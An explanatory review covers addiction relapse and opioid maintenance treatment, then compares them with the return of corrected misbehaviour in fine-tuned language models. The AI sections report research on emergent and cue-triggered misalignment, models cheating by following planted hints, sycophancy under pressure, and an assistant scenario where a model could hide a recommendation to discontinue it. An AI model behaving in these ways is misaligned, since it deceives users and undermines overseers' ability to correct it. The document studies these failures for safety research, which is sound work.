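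A third approach tries to change the original memory. Recalling a memory may briefly make it open to change, so extinction shortly after a reminder of the drug might weaken the old learning. In 2012 Yan-Xue Xue and colleagues reported that this reduced the return of drug seeking in rats. They also tested people who had stopped using heroin. Those who saw a brief reminder of the drug ten minutes before extinction craved heroin less in response to its cues, even six months later.

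Later results have been encouraging but limited. In a 2017 trial of 88 smokers, Germeroth and colleagues found that those who watched a smoking video before extinction had less craving and smoked fewer cigarettes a month later than those who watched a neutral video. Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues cite an experiment in which rodents that drank beer, with or without alcohol, before extinction were slower to resume seeking alcohol in the old setting. Lower craving and fewer cigarettes are useful, but they don't amount to preventing relapse.

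### Why exposure works better for phobias

Exposure is an effective treatment for specific phobias and other anxiety disorders (Martin, LaRowe and Malcolm, 2010, *Progress in cue exposure therapy for the treatment of addictive disorders*). The basic method is similar to cue exposure for addiction. Someone who fears spiders stays near one until the fear subsides.

One important difference from treating a phobia is that later experience can work against what the patient learned in the clinic. A person who expects a house spider to hurt them is usually wrong, and every harmless encounter after treatment confirms this. Drinkers are right to expect an effect from alcohol, so even if the clinic withholds the drink, their next drink outside will work as before and strengthen the old association.

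Some researchers instead stress that people with phobias want to avoid what they fear, while people with addictions want the drug. But Kiyak and colleagues point out that exposure also seems to help with binge eating, where people want the food. They cite two other possible explanations. Abstinent people with alcohol dependence may extinguish responses to alcohol cues more slowly than light drinkers do. Those with dependence may also return to homes and social lives in which alcohol is always available, and exposure sessions don't change that.

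## Opioid maintenance, detoxification and relapse after tapering

Unlike cue exposure therapy, maintenance treatment for opioid addiction mostly doesn't try to weaken what a patient has learned about the drug. Patients take methadone or buprenorphine regularly, often for years, and while they do, they use less heroin and are less likely to die. Most patients who stop the medication return to opioids soon afterward, and by then they may have lost the tolerance that protected them from an overdose.

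### How the medicines work

Heroin, opioid painkillers and methadone all activate the mu-opioid receptor, a protein on neurons that affect pain, pleasure and breathing. With repeated use the neurons adapt, so the same dose has less effect. When the drug wears off, these adaptations remain for a time without the drug to counteract them, causing withdrawal symptoms such as cramps, sweating and sleeplessness. Heroin wears off within hours, so a dependent user may go through intoxication and early withdrawal several times a day.

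Methadone lasts for a day or more, so one daily dose keeps the receptors active enough to prevent withdrawal. The drug's level in the body changes too slowly to make an accustomed patient feel high. Methadone also keeps tolerance high, so heroin taken on top has less effect. It is a full agonist, which means it can activate the receptor fully. Its effects keep growing with the dose, and too much can stop a person's breathing.

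Buprenorphine is a partial agonist, which means it activates the receptor only partly. Above a certain dose, taking more adds little effect. It also binds tightly, so heroin cannot easily displace it. Kakko's thesis, *Improving maintenance treatment of heroin addiction* (2009), describes buprenorphine as safer than methadone because it leaves a wider margin before an overdose.

Naltrexone is an antagonist, which occupies the receptor without activating it. It blocks heroin but does not prevent withdrawal. It causes sudden withdrawal in anyone who still has opioids in their body, so patients have to go through detoxification before starting it. Unlike the other two medicines, it does not maintain tolerance.

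In detoxification, clinicians often give an opioid medicine and reduce the dose to zero over about five to ten days. A taper is any gradual reduction like this, including one that takes months at the end of a long treatment. In maintenance treatment, clinicians keep prescribing methadone or buprenorphine with no fixed end date.

Detoxification used to be the standard first step. *Prior National Drug Abuse Treatment Clinical Trials Network (CTN) opioid use disorder trials* reports that the US network's first two buprenorphine trials defined success as completing a 13-day taper with no opioids in the urine on day 13. This measure misses relapses right after the taper, when the risk is highest.

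### Trials of stopping and continuing

Kakko and colleagues compared maintenance with a short taper in 40 Swedish heroin patients (*1-year retention and social function after buprenorphine-assisted relapse prevention treatment*, 2003). Half took 16 mg of buprenorphine a day for a year. The others took falling doses for six days and then a placebo. Everyone had group therapy to prevent relapse, weekly counselling and supervised urine tests three times a week. After a year, 75% of the buprenorphine group were still in treatment, compared with none of the placebo group. About three-quarters of the urine tests from patients who stayed were free of illicit drugs.

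Staying in treatment is not the same as abstinence, and patients on a placebo had less reason to keep coming. But the trade news service BioWorld reports that some of the placebo group died during the year, while nobody on buprenorphine did, so the placebo patients had not simply recovered and left.

Weiss and colleagues (2011), in *Adjunctive counseling during brief and extended buprenorphine-naloxone treatment for prescription opioid dependence*, studied 653 US outpatients. In the first phase, patients took the medicine for two weeks and tapered off it over two more. After another eight weeks, only 43 (6.6%) had a successful outcome, which meant little or no opioid use. Of the rest, 360 entered a second phase, with 12 weeks of medicine, a four-week taper and eight weeks of follow-up. At the end of the 12 weeks, 177 (49.2%) were doing well, but eight weeks after the taper, only 31 (8.6%)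 were. Adding drug counselling to the regular medical visits made no difference in either phase.

The second phase compared the same patients on and off the medicine, so differences between people cannot explain the fall. But it had no group that stayed on the medicine, and some patients might have got worse even if they had kept taking it.

David Fiellin and colleagues included such a group in a 2014 trial of 113 people dependent on prescription opioids, described in Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Primary care-based buprenorphine taper vs maintenance therapy for prescription opioid dependence*. Once everyone was stable on buprenorphine, the researchers randomly assigned them either to stay on it for 14 weeks or to take a steady dose for four weeks and then taper over three. The taper group therefore had no buprenorphine for the last seven weeks, unless they relapsed and restarted it.

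| Outcome | Taper (57 people) | Maintenance (56 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Opioid-free urine samples, first seven weeks | 46% | 49% |
| Opioid-free urine samples, last seven weeks | 33% | 64% |
| Days of illicit opioid use per week, first seven weeks | 1.08 | 0.97 |
| Days of illicit opioid use per week, last seven weeks | 1.27 | 0.47 |
| Completed the trial | 11% | 66% |

The two groups did about equally well until the taper ended. About half of the later gap in urine results came from the maintenance group improving further, and most of the rest from the taper group getting worse. Sixteen people in the taper group went back on buprenorphine. The researchers offered naltrexone to anyone who went a week without opioids after the taper, but only two people accepted it.

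A slower taper may help somewhat. The Hospitalist reports a trial in which Stacey Sigmon and colleagues assigned 70 people to tapers of one, two or four weeks. Longer tapers worked better, and the researchers suggested that some patients can do well with a careful taper followed by naltrexone. But Weiss and colleagues' second taper also took four weeks, and few of their patients did well after it.

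### What remains after maintenance

These trials show that buprenorphine lowers the risk of relapse while patients take it, but they also suggest that it leaves much of the disposition to use opioids in place. In Weiss and colleagues' trial, 8.6% of patients did well after 12 weeks of treatment and a taper, compared with 6.6% after two weeks and a taper. This comparison is slightly biased against the longer treatment, because everyone who received it had already failed the shorter one. Twelve weeks is also short, since many patients take buprenorphine for years.

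Some patients may also relapse after tapering because stopping buprenorphine causes withdrawal, and they take an opioid to relieve it. Their relapse would then be due more to dependence on the medicine than to the original addiction. A trial in Malaysia makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. HealthDay reports that Richard Schottenfeld and colleagues gave 126 heroin patients counselling plus buprenorphine, naltrexone or a placebo for 24 weeks. All the patients had already been through detoxification, but those on buprenorphine still stayed abstinent longer than those on the placebo. Naltrexone did no better than the placebo on any outcome.

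Maintenance and extinction both suppress drug use without removing its causes. Extinction depends on new learning that is tied to a setting, whereas maintenance medicine works wherever the patient goes, but only while the patient keeps taking it. In McLellan and colleagues' comparison with chronic illness, losing that effect is like blood pressure rising after a patient stops taking blood pressure tablets.

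### Loss of tolerance and overdose

Tolerance falls during abstinence, but people still remember their usual dose. Suppose a man has been injecting enough heroin to kill someone who had never used it. After four weeks in a clinic, his body responds much more like a new user's. If he then injects his old dose, he may stop breathing. Injecting in an unfamiliar place can weaken his remaining tolerance.

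Strang, McCambridge and colleagues (2003), in *Loss of tolerance and overdose mortality after inpatient opiate detoxification*, followed 137 patients from a 28-day inpatient programme in London. They grouped the patients by their likely opiate tolerance when they left and recorded deaths over the next 12 months.

| Group on leaving | Patients | Overdose deaths | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still tolerant: did not complete detoxification | 43 | 0 | 0 |
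| Reduced tolerance: completed detoxification but left the programme early | 57 | 0 | 1 |
| Lost tolerance: completed detoxification and the programme | 37 | 3 | 1 |

All three overdose deaths occurred within four months, among patients who had completed the programme and whom the clinic would have counted as successes. If completing the programme were unrelated to overdose, the chance of all three deaths falling in that group would be about 2%.

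Loss of tolerance is the most natural explanation, but there were only three deaths, and the patients who died also differed from the rest in other ways. For example, they were more likely to have been living alone, and a person who overdoses alone has nobody to call an ambulance. Strang and colleagues called for urgent replication.

Larger studies confirm that the weeks after discharge are dangerous. The Recovery Research Institute's *Navigating inpatient care with opioid use disorder* summarises records of 81,519 admissions for detoxification in Massachusetts. An overdose followed 9% of the admissions, and about a fifth of these overdoses occurred within 14 days of leaving some form of inpatient care. Of the fatal overdoses, 77% followed detoxification with no further inpatient treatment, but 76% of all the admissions also had no further inpatient treatment, so the figure is not evidence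 that further inpatient care prevents deaths.

### Deaths in and out of treatment

*Mortality risk during and after opioid substitution treatment* (Sordo, Barrio and colleagues, 2017) combined 19 cohort studies covering about 123,000 people treated with methadone and 16,000 treated with buprenorphine. The table gives deaths per 1,000 person-years, the number expected if 1,000 people were followed for a year.

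| Medicine and cause of death | In treatment | Out of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Methadone, all causes | 11.3 | 36.1 |
| Methadone, overdose | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| Buprenorphine, all causes | 4.3 | 9.5 |
| Buprenorphine, overdose (one cohort) | 1.4 | 4.6 |

Santo, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Association of opioid agonist treatment with all-cause mortality*, found much the same in 36 cohorts with about 750,000 people. The death rate during treatment was a little under half the rate outside it. In the four weeks after stopping, the death rate was about six times as high as during treatment. *Non-fatal overdose risk during and after opioid agonist treatment* reports a similar pattern for non-fatal overdoses, which were about 13 times as frequent in the four weeks after stopping as during treatment that had lasted more than four weeks.

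In *Opioid agonist treatment and risk of mortality*, Pearce, Min and colleagues used records of 55,347 people in British Columbia to track death rates week by week after treatment stopped. In the first week after stopping methadone, patients died at 84 times the rate of people of the same age and sex in the general population. The ratio was about 22 in the second week and 7 after twelve weeks. For buprenorphine, it was 31 in the first week.

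Treatment mattered more as fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, spread through the illegal supply. Before fentanyl, people out of treatment died at 2.1 times the rate of people in treatment. By the end of the study, this ratio had risen to 3.4 because deaths rose only among people out of treatment.

Lost tolerance probably does not explain all of the peak in the first week, because a patient who abruptly stops taking methadone is still fairly tolerant for the first few days. Part of the peak comes from how the researchers classified deaths. A patient who took Monday's dose, missed Tuesday's and died that night counted as out of treatment, although she might have returned on Wednesday. When Pearce and colleagues counted deaths in such short gaps as deaths in treatment, the overall ratio fell from 2.5 to 1.6.

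People who stay in treatment may also differ from those who leave. Santo and colleagues found that deaths from cancer were 28% less common during treatment. Methadone does not treat cancer, so some of this difference must reflect who stays in treatment, or the other medical care they receive there. But drug-related deaths were 59% less common. Even if selection explained the whole cancer result and lowered drug-related deaths by the same proportion, correcting for it would still leave drug-related deaths about 43% less common in treatment. In the cohorts where Sordo and colleagues could compare results before and after adjusting for patients' characteristics, the adjustment either left the advantage of treatment unchanged or increased it.

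Maintenance also seems to do better than a longer stay in residential care. The Recovery Research Institute's *Life after detox* summarises a Massachusetts study of 61,819 detoxification episodes. In the following year, opioid-related deaths per 100 person-years were 1.42 without treatment, 1.06 with residential treatment and 0.52 with medication.

In that study, people who had just stopped medication still died less often than people who had received no treatment, which seems to conflict with the results from the other cohorts. This is probably because the study counted any month with at least one day of treatment as a treated month, so many deaths in the first days after stopping would have counted as deaths during treatment.

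### Long-acting injections

Most patients take buprenorphine daily, as a tablet or film that dissolves under the tongue. Injections that last a week or a month remove the daily decision to take it. Recent trials suggest that these injections help in some situations but do not solve the problem of dropout.

*Emergency department-initiated buprenorphine for opioid use disorder* compared a seven-day buprenorphine injection with daily doses. Consultant360 reports that the trial included nearly 2,000 people at 29 US hospitals. A week after starting, 40.5% of the injection group and 38.5% of the daily group were in treatment, which was not a significant difference.

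Winhusen, Lofwall and colleagues (2026) compared weekly buprenorphine injections with daily doses in a trial of 140 pregnant women. Abstinence from illicit opioids during pregnancy was 82.5% with injections and 72.6% with daily doses, according to epocrates' *Weekly injectable buprenorphine safe, effective in pregnancy and postpartum* (2026). After the birth, abstinence fell in both groups and the difference disappeared.

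Another trial compared giving the first injection on the day treatment started with giving it after at least a week of daily doses. According to epocrates, retention at the second injection was 11.8 percentage points higher with the same-day start. This may be partly because the same-day group had less time to drop out before the first injection.

Many patients still stop treatment. *Enhancing Compliance Through Local Anesthesia in Extended-Release Buprenorphine Therapy* cites one study in which 48% stopped monthly injections within three months, and another in which 47% were still in treatment after 96 weeks.

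Because an injection wears off slowly, some doctors also use it as a taper. *Characterizing withdrawal from long-acting injectable buprenorphine* followed 15 people who stopped monthly injections. Their withdrawal was mild and typically peaked about six weeks after the last dose, but craving rose gradually over the 16-week study. The researchers excluded anyone who dropped out in the first four weeks, so the results may look better than usual.

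Withdrawal can also begin much later. Woods, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Reconsidering the usefulness of using long-acting injectable buprenorphine as a tapering tool*, describe a man whose symptoms began four months after a single injection. A small dose of naltrexone made them clearly worse.

### When, if ever, to stop

Nobody has established how long maintenance should last. Sonoda, Hilmer and Bello (2025), in *Practical guidance for navigating buprenorphine discontinuation*, cite US professional advice to continue for as long as the patient benefits, which can mean for life. They also cite a study in which people who had taken buprenorphine for longer were no less likely to die after stopping. But *Social Listening for Patient Experiences With Stopping Extended-Release Buprenorphine* cites research in which patients treated for longer generally had better outcomes, including more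 sustained abstinence. Patients who stay in treatment longer may have been more stable to begin with, so neither result shows what an extra year of treatment would do for a given person.

Many patients stop buprenorphine treatment early. *Prescribing Characteristics Associated With Opioid Overdose Following Buprenorphine Taper* describes a cohort of 5,774 people who tapered off the drug, half of whom had begun the taper within about four months of starting treatment.

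Some people do stop buprenorphine successfully. *A Retrospective Survey of Buprenorphine Substitute Treatment With Minimal Dosage* describes 13 patients who gradually came off it and had been free of opioids for about two years on average. They had started on unusually low doses, around 1 mg a day. The survey selected patients who were doing well, so it cannot show how many others tried to stop and relapsed.

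Sonoda and colleagues consider a taper reasonable for a patient with five stable years, a home and a job, but risky for one who still uses fentanyl several times a week and has no stable housing. In their example, the daily dose falls from 8 mg to 4, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.75 and finally 0.5 mg, and each step lasts from a week to several months. They advise patients to return to an earlier dose if craving becomes hard to manage, and to keep naloxone at home to reverse an overdose.

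A large US trial, described in Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Optimizing Retention, Duration and Discontinuation Strategies for Opioid Use Disorder Pharmacotherapy*, may provide better evidence. It tests ways of keeping patients in treatment, then ways of stopping treatment, and looks for characteristics that distinguish people who can stop safely. BiotechHunter lists 1,516 participants and a completion date of the end of December 2026 for the main data collection.

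### Objections to maintenance

Patients on methadone or buprenorphine remain physically dependent on an opioid, but under DSM-5, dependence on a prescribed medicine does not by itself count as addiction. A patient who no longer craves or misuses opioids, and who has a job and a settled family life, does not have the problems that define addiction. Some people still object that maintenance replaces one addiction with another, and *Just call it “treatment”* describes a traditional view in the recovery movement that remission produced by medication alone is not genuine, because the person has not changed.

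Dependence on the medicine still has drawbacks. Patients have good reasons to want to stop, although those reasons do not make stopping safer. Sonoda and colleagues list several, including stigma, regular clinic visits, difficulty travelling, gaps in insurance and worries about their jobs. Some patients also feel pressure from mutual-help groups that do not accept medication.

Dropout is a more serious objection, since only 40–50% of patients are still in treatment after six months. The first weeks of methadone are also risky, because the starting dose may be too high or the patient may take heroin as well. A patient who soon drops out therefore faces the dangers of both starting and leaving treatment and gets little of the benefit in between.

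We can roughly estimate from Sordo and colleagues' figures how long a patient must stay in methadone treatment to benefit overall. Deaths per 1,000 person-years were 11.4 in the first four weeks of treatment and 5.8 after that, then 32.1 in the first four weeks after stopping and 13.5 later. If someone who never started treatment would face a rate of 13.5, a patient who starts and later stops must spend about three months in treatment before the lower risk during it outweighs the higher risk just after leaving. The true time is probably shorter, because people seeking treatment are often using heavily and would likely face a rate above 13.5 without it. A health service has to judge a programme by everyone who starts it, including those who drop out, although dropout does not show that the medicine fails people who take it.

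The choice of medicine involves a similar trade-off. Buprenorphine is safer in overdose, but patients tend to stay on methadone longer. In the second trial in Kakko's thesis, 96 patients either started on buprenorphine and moved to methadone if necessary, or took methadone from the start. The two groups had almost identical results, and 46% of those who completed the buprenorphine-first approach never needed methadone.

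Patients can also sell their medicine or give it away (diversion). A dose of methadone that suits a tolerant patient can kill someone who is not used to opioids. Many buprenorphine tablets contain naloxone, which has little effect under the tongue but can cause withdrawal if a dependent person injects it. Clinics can also watch patients take each dose, as Kakko and colleagues did for at least six months, or give injections, which leave patients nothing to sell. But daily supervision makes treatment harder to combine with a job, and patients who leave treatment because of it face higher death rates.

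## When corrected behaviour returns in language models

Developers often change a language model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Broad harmful behaviour that follows training on a narrow kind of bad example is called emergent misalignment. Developers can try to correct it by fine-tuning the model again on good examples, but the behaviour may later return.

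Reversion, the return of corrected behaviour, can happen in two ways. The input may change while the model stays the same, much as an extinguished response can return in a different setting. Or further training may change the model itself.

The effects of narrow training seem to spread because the training strengthens something the model already contains. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers blocked a small part of a model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning, and broad misalignment did not develop. When they blocked a random part of the same size, 27.5% of answers were still misaligned. Adding the activity from the first part to a model that had not been fine-tuned also made it misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that stopping fine-tuning early usually prevented emergent misalignment while keeping over 90% of the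 performance on the intended task, although this did not work for bad medical advice.

### Cues from the original training

Corrective training usually reduces misalignment on standard tests. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) paired 12 sets of bad examples with 12 sets of good ones, and misalignment was low after correction in most combinations. But standard tests can miss conditional misalignment, which appears only when the input resembles the training data that caused it.

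In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. They asked three separately trained copies eight open-ended questions, 100 times each. The copies gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the instructions asked for a format resembling the code training, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the ordinary rate.

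The effect is small, at about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400 (0.41%). A developer who knew the right format and tested it 100 times would have about a one in three chance of seeing a misaligned answer. At the same rate, a million such requests would produce about 4,000 misaligned answers, but the eight questions were chosen to reveal misalignment, so ordinary requests might produce far fewer.

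The effect was much larger when the bad and good examples were mixed in one training set. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time in the code-like format and under 0.4% without it. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 31.2% and under 2.1%. Mixing is a way to prevent misalignment, whereas the 10,000 good examples were used afterwards to correct it. The 22.3% figure is therefore strong evidence that standard tests can miss misalignment, but it doesn't show how often a corrected behaviour returns.

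The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were safe and contained no fish. When a message mentioned a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the message was about being bored on a road trip.

A third method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable or expected, so that the model is less likely to behave badly when the instruction is absent. Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction could later trigger misalignment, and that harmless instructions with similar wording or even the opposite meaning sometimes did too. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers instead of another model's, the original instruction produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time rather than 21.6%, and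 the similar and opposite instructions produced none.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same weakness in a version that uses an invented word. On questions close to the training material, misalignment rose from 21% to between 38% and 51% when the prompt said the model was in quarantine, sandbox or simulation mode. None of these prompts contained the invented word.

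### Why ordinary good examples leave the cue effect in place

Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, argue that the model learns a misleading association. If every training conversation about security ends with bad advice, the model can use the topic to predict when to behave badly. Adding more good examples on other topics does not contradict this association.

The researchers tested the idea by fine-tuning a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice. They added good examples equal to 20% of that number. In some versions, half of the good examples were copies of the other half, with the same answers but an extra sentence about a user's situation. That sentence came from either everyday conversations or the bad training set. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to general questions after a sentence related to the bad training.

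| Good examples added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Ordinary good examples | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half with a sentence from everyday conversations | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half with a sentence from the bad training set | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Without the related sentence, the models trained with ordinary good examples gave misaligned answers only 1.9–5.6% of the time. Repeating the good examples without an extra sentence did not help, so the improvement came from the added sentences.

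The method stops misalignment from spreading to general questions, but when a user directly asked for advice on the topic of the bad training, over 90% of the answers were still misaligned. Mai and Kaczér deliberately left this behaviour alone because a company that offers fine-tuning may not know whether a customer's examples are harmful. They tested only one model, and their cues came from the same topics as the added sentences, so an unexpected kind of cue might still bring the misalignment back.

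### Pressure and conflict in the prompt

Pressure and conflict can also change how a model behaves. But the main experiments used ordinary released models, so their results show what can provoke bad behaviour, not whether pressure brings back behaviour that developers have trained out.

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested 23 models in 11 scenarios, with about 629,000 runs in total. In one scenario, an AI assistant sorting messages for a chief executive could hide a recommendation to discontinue it. The researchers varied 12 features of the scenarios independently. Giving the model a goal, or creating a conflict between its goals and those of the humans, had some of the largest effects on unsanctioned behaviour. Where either feature had a clear effect, it increased this behaviour in 92% of cases. Threats to replace or restrict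 the model had less consistent effects.

The researchers had adjusted the scenarios until some bad behaviour appeared, and some models stated that they were being tested. Some of the behaviour may also have been harmless. In one scenario, recent Claude models counted as misbehaving if they did not send a time-sensitive email, but they had often stopped to ask the user for clarification.

Pressure from the user can change one behaviour a lot and another hardly at all. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) reports that in eight models, such pressure raised sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by 66 percentage points for simple requests and 49 for complex ones. The share of advice that lost sight of the user's goal changed by at most 2.5 points.

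Models also differ in how much pressure from users affects them. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) tested how models discuss armed and political conflicts. When users pushed for a false equivalence between the two sides, DeepSeek-V3.2's failure rate rose from 26% to 87%. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking failed about 7% of the time with or without this pressure.

To test whether pressure causes reversion, researchers would need to train a behaviour into a model, correct it, and then ask the model the same questions with and without pressure. They would also need to compare it with a model that never had this training, since pressure might produce the behaviour in any model.

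### Renewed training on the bad examples

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, studied the second route, further training. They first trained models to misbehave in one of two ways. Some cheated on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. Others, trained on insecure code, gave harmful answers to a wide range of questions.

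The researchers then compared several correction methods. In supervised correction, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They then trained the corrected models on the original kind of bad example again.

The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B gave misaligned answers after renewed training on insecure code. The first row shows a model with no earlier training on insecure code. Both reinforcement learning models had a short supervised correction first.

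| Correction | Before renewed training | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Supervised | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with half-finished bad answers | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

Misalignment returned faster after supervised correction than after reinforcement learning. But even the model corrected with supervised training became misaligned more slowly than the untouched model. Animals usually show the opposite pattern, resuming a drug faster than they first learned to take it. Another correction method, which trained the model to recognise its own writing, left it about as easy to misalign as the untouched model.

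Cheating was easier to bring back. He and colleagues measured it as the share of questions that the model answered correctly without a hint but got wrong with one because it followed the hint. Supervised correction reduced this share from 70.3% to 5.9%. The share was 7.5% after renewed training on 500 examples of cheating and 35.5% after 2,000. A model that seems stable after a little renewed training may therefore change quickly with more.

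Superficial features of the training examples can also make a correction look more durable than it is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. About 40 good examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the second round of bad advice barely raised it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round made the model misaligned again.

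### Practising recovery from half-finished bad answers

He and colleagues' own method, called PEARL, trains a model to recover after it has begun to answer badly:

1. The researchers collect bad answers from the misbehaving model.
2. They cut each answer off at a random point and give the beginning to the model they are correcting.
3. The model writes several continuations. Training rewards those that recover and penalises those that carry on with the bad answer.
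4. The model also answers the same questions from the start, so that it keeps practising ordinary good answers.

A partly corrected model seldom begins a bad answer, so ordinary reinforcement learning gives it little practice at recovering partway through one. Starting the model from half-finished bad answers during training gives it that practice.

Much of the improvement over supervised correction came from reinforcement learning itself. In a comparison without supervised correction first, the researchers used the same number of practice answers for ordinary reinforcement learning and PEARL. After renewed training on 18,000 examples of insecure code, misalignment was 1.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.12% with PEARL, compared with 14.8% for supervised correction.

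The same AI model scored the answers during PEARL training and in the main test, so PEARL could have taught models to write answers that this judge scores well. Three other AI judges also gave PEARL the lowest misalignment rates after renewed training. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, supervised correction held up better than PEARL after renewed training on 2,000 examples of cheating, perhaps because the correction examples dealt directly with the planted hints.

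### Further training on unrelated material

Companies often continue to train a model for reasons unrelated to its earlier faults. He and colleagues tested this with 6,000 examples of reasoning that had nothing to do with cheating or insecure code. In GPT-OSS-20B, cheating changed as follows:

| Correction | Before unrelated training | After unrelated training |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.9% | 11.1% |
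| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% |

The cheating rate about doubled in each case, but from a low level. The test had 200 questions, and the models answered a little over half of them correctly without a hint. After supervised correction, cheating rose from about 7 questions to about 12, but in Qwen3-4B it hardly changed (3.9% to 4.5%).

Broad misalignment did not return. After supervised correction it fell from 3.6% to 0.9%, and with the other methods it stayed below 1%.

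These seemingly inconsistent results could both occur if unrelated training moves a model back towards its original behaviour. Before GPT-OSS-20B was trained to cheat, it followed the planted hint on 26.1% of the questions it could otherwise answer, and its rate of misaligned answers was about 1.5%. Moving back towards those rates would increase cheating and reduce broad misalignment. He and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the small change in Qwen3-4B gives it little support, since that model's original cheating rate was 19.8%.

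In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) looked for such a drift and found none. They built several models from scratch, varying how often the initial training text described AI systems behaving well or badly. They gave all the models the same fine-tuning to make them helpful and safe, then trained them on about 1.9 million harmless conversations containing multiple-choice questions and computer code. Throughout this last stage, the models chose misaligned actions about as often as they had at its start.

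This is good evidence that a large amount of further training does not always undo earlier changes. However, the models were small and only had to choose between two actions in the test. Their safety fine-tuning had also focused on misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test covered deception and power-seeking. The result is therefore weaker evidence about whether a correction aimed at a specific fault would last.

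Refusals of harmful requests were less stable in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026). After researchers trained several models on 60,000 examples from a chemistry education dataset, direct harmful requests succeeded between 20% and 60% of the time, up from about 2%. Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples kept the rate at about 2%. Unrelated training can therefore weaken some safety behaviour quickly, but including a small amount of the earlier safety training can prevent this.

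### A theory of rebound and relearning

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive an equation for how the share of good answers changes during supervised fine-tuning. If an answer is a single word and training on one answer does not affect others, the equation simplifies to:

change in S ∝ S(1 − S) × (rebound + drive)

rebound = −S × G + (1 − S) × B

S is the share of good answers. G measures how concentrated the good answers are on a few words. It is 1 if every good answer is the same word and 0.1 if ten words are equally likely. B is the same measure for the bad answers. The drive is how much more the new training examples resemble the model's good answers than its bad ones.

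Suppose 90% of a model's answers are good and the bad ones are spread evenly over ten words. If the good answers are also spread evenly over ten words, the rebound is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. If the good answers are always the same word, the rebound is −0.89, about eleven times as strong. The rebound should matter most during unrelated training, which pushes the model little in either direction.

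The theory therefore predicts that a correction based on varied examples will last longer. In tests on two small models, versions trained for safety on narrower sets of examples lost it faster, even when later training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. The theory also implies that misaligned states are unstable, and a few steps of good training did greatly reduce emergent misalignment.

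Huang and colleagues also predict that earlier training leaves a trace that speeds up relearning. They trained models on one kind of behaviour, reversed it until the models scored about the same as at the start, and then repeated the first training. Models given more of the first training relearned the behaviour faster. This held for safe answers, emergent misalignment, and positive or negative film reviews.

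He and colleagues' results appear to conflict with this, because their corrected models became misaligned more slowly than an untouched model. But safety training may slow relearning even if earlier exposure to bad examples speeds it up, and in their experiment the slowing could have been the larger effect. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the same safety training to two models, only one of which had previously been trained on insecure code, and then training both on insecure code.

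Huang and colleagues did not measure the rebound and drive directly, so their experiments show only that models behave broadly as the equation predicts. They derived the main result for supervised fine-tuning with limited data, and it may not hold for reinforcement learning or for the much larger training runs of leading AI companies.

### Whether earlier training can make a model more resistant

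A model's earlier training may also affect how easily bad examples misalign it. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. A comparison model received the same amount of training without these conversations. The researchers then trained both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The model trained on the conversations stayed better aligned and also resisted harmful prompts better.

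Tice and colleagues had less success when they changed the text used in initial training. Adding stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems made their models choose misaligned actions much less often, but all the models still developed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Rewarding good behaviour may protect a model better than training it on descriptions of good behaviour, but the two experiments also used very different models. Jagadeesh and colleagues say further work is needed to find out what produced the resistance.

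## How far addiction relapse is a guide to reversion in AI models

The comparison between addiction relapse and reversion in AI models can be written as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Corrective training suppresses a disposition without erasing it.
2. The suppression depends on the setting in which the correction took place.
3. Inputs that resemble the original training bring the disposition back.
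4. Therefore, a model that passes tests in the correction setting may still fail elsewhere.

The premises are findings about how rats behave after extinction training. Experiments on rats cannot establish how a language model behaves, so each premise needs support from experiments on models.

### Whether correction leaves the disposition in place

Researchers can look for a surviving disposition by searching for an input that brings the behaviour back, or by repeating the bad training and checking whether the model learns the behaviour faster than a model that never had it.

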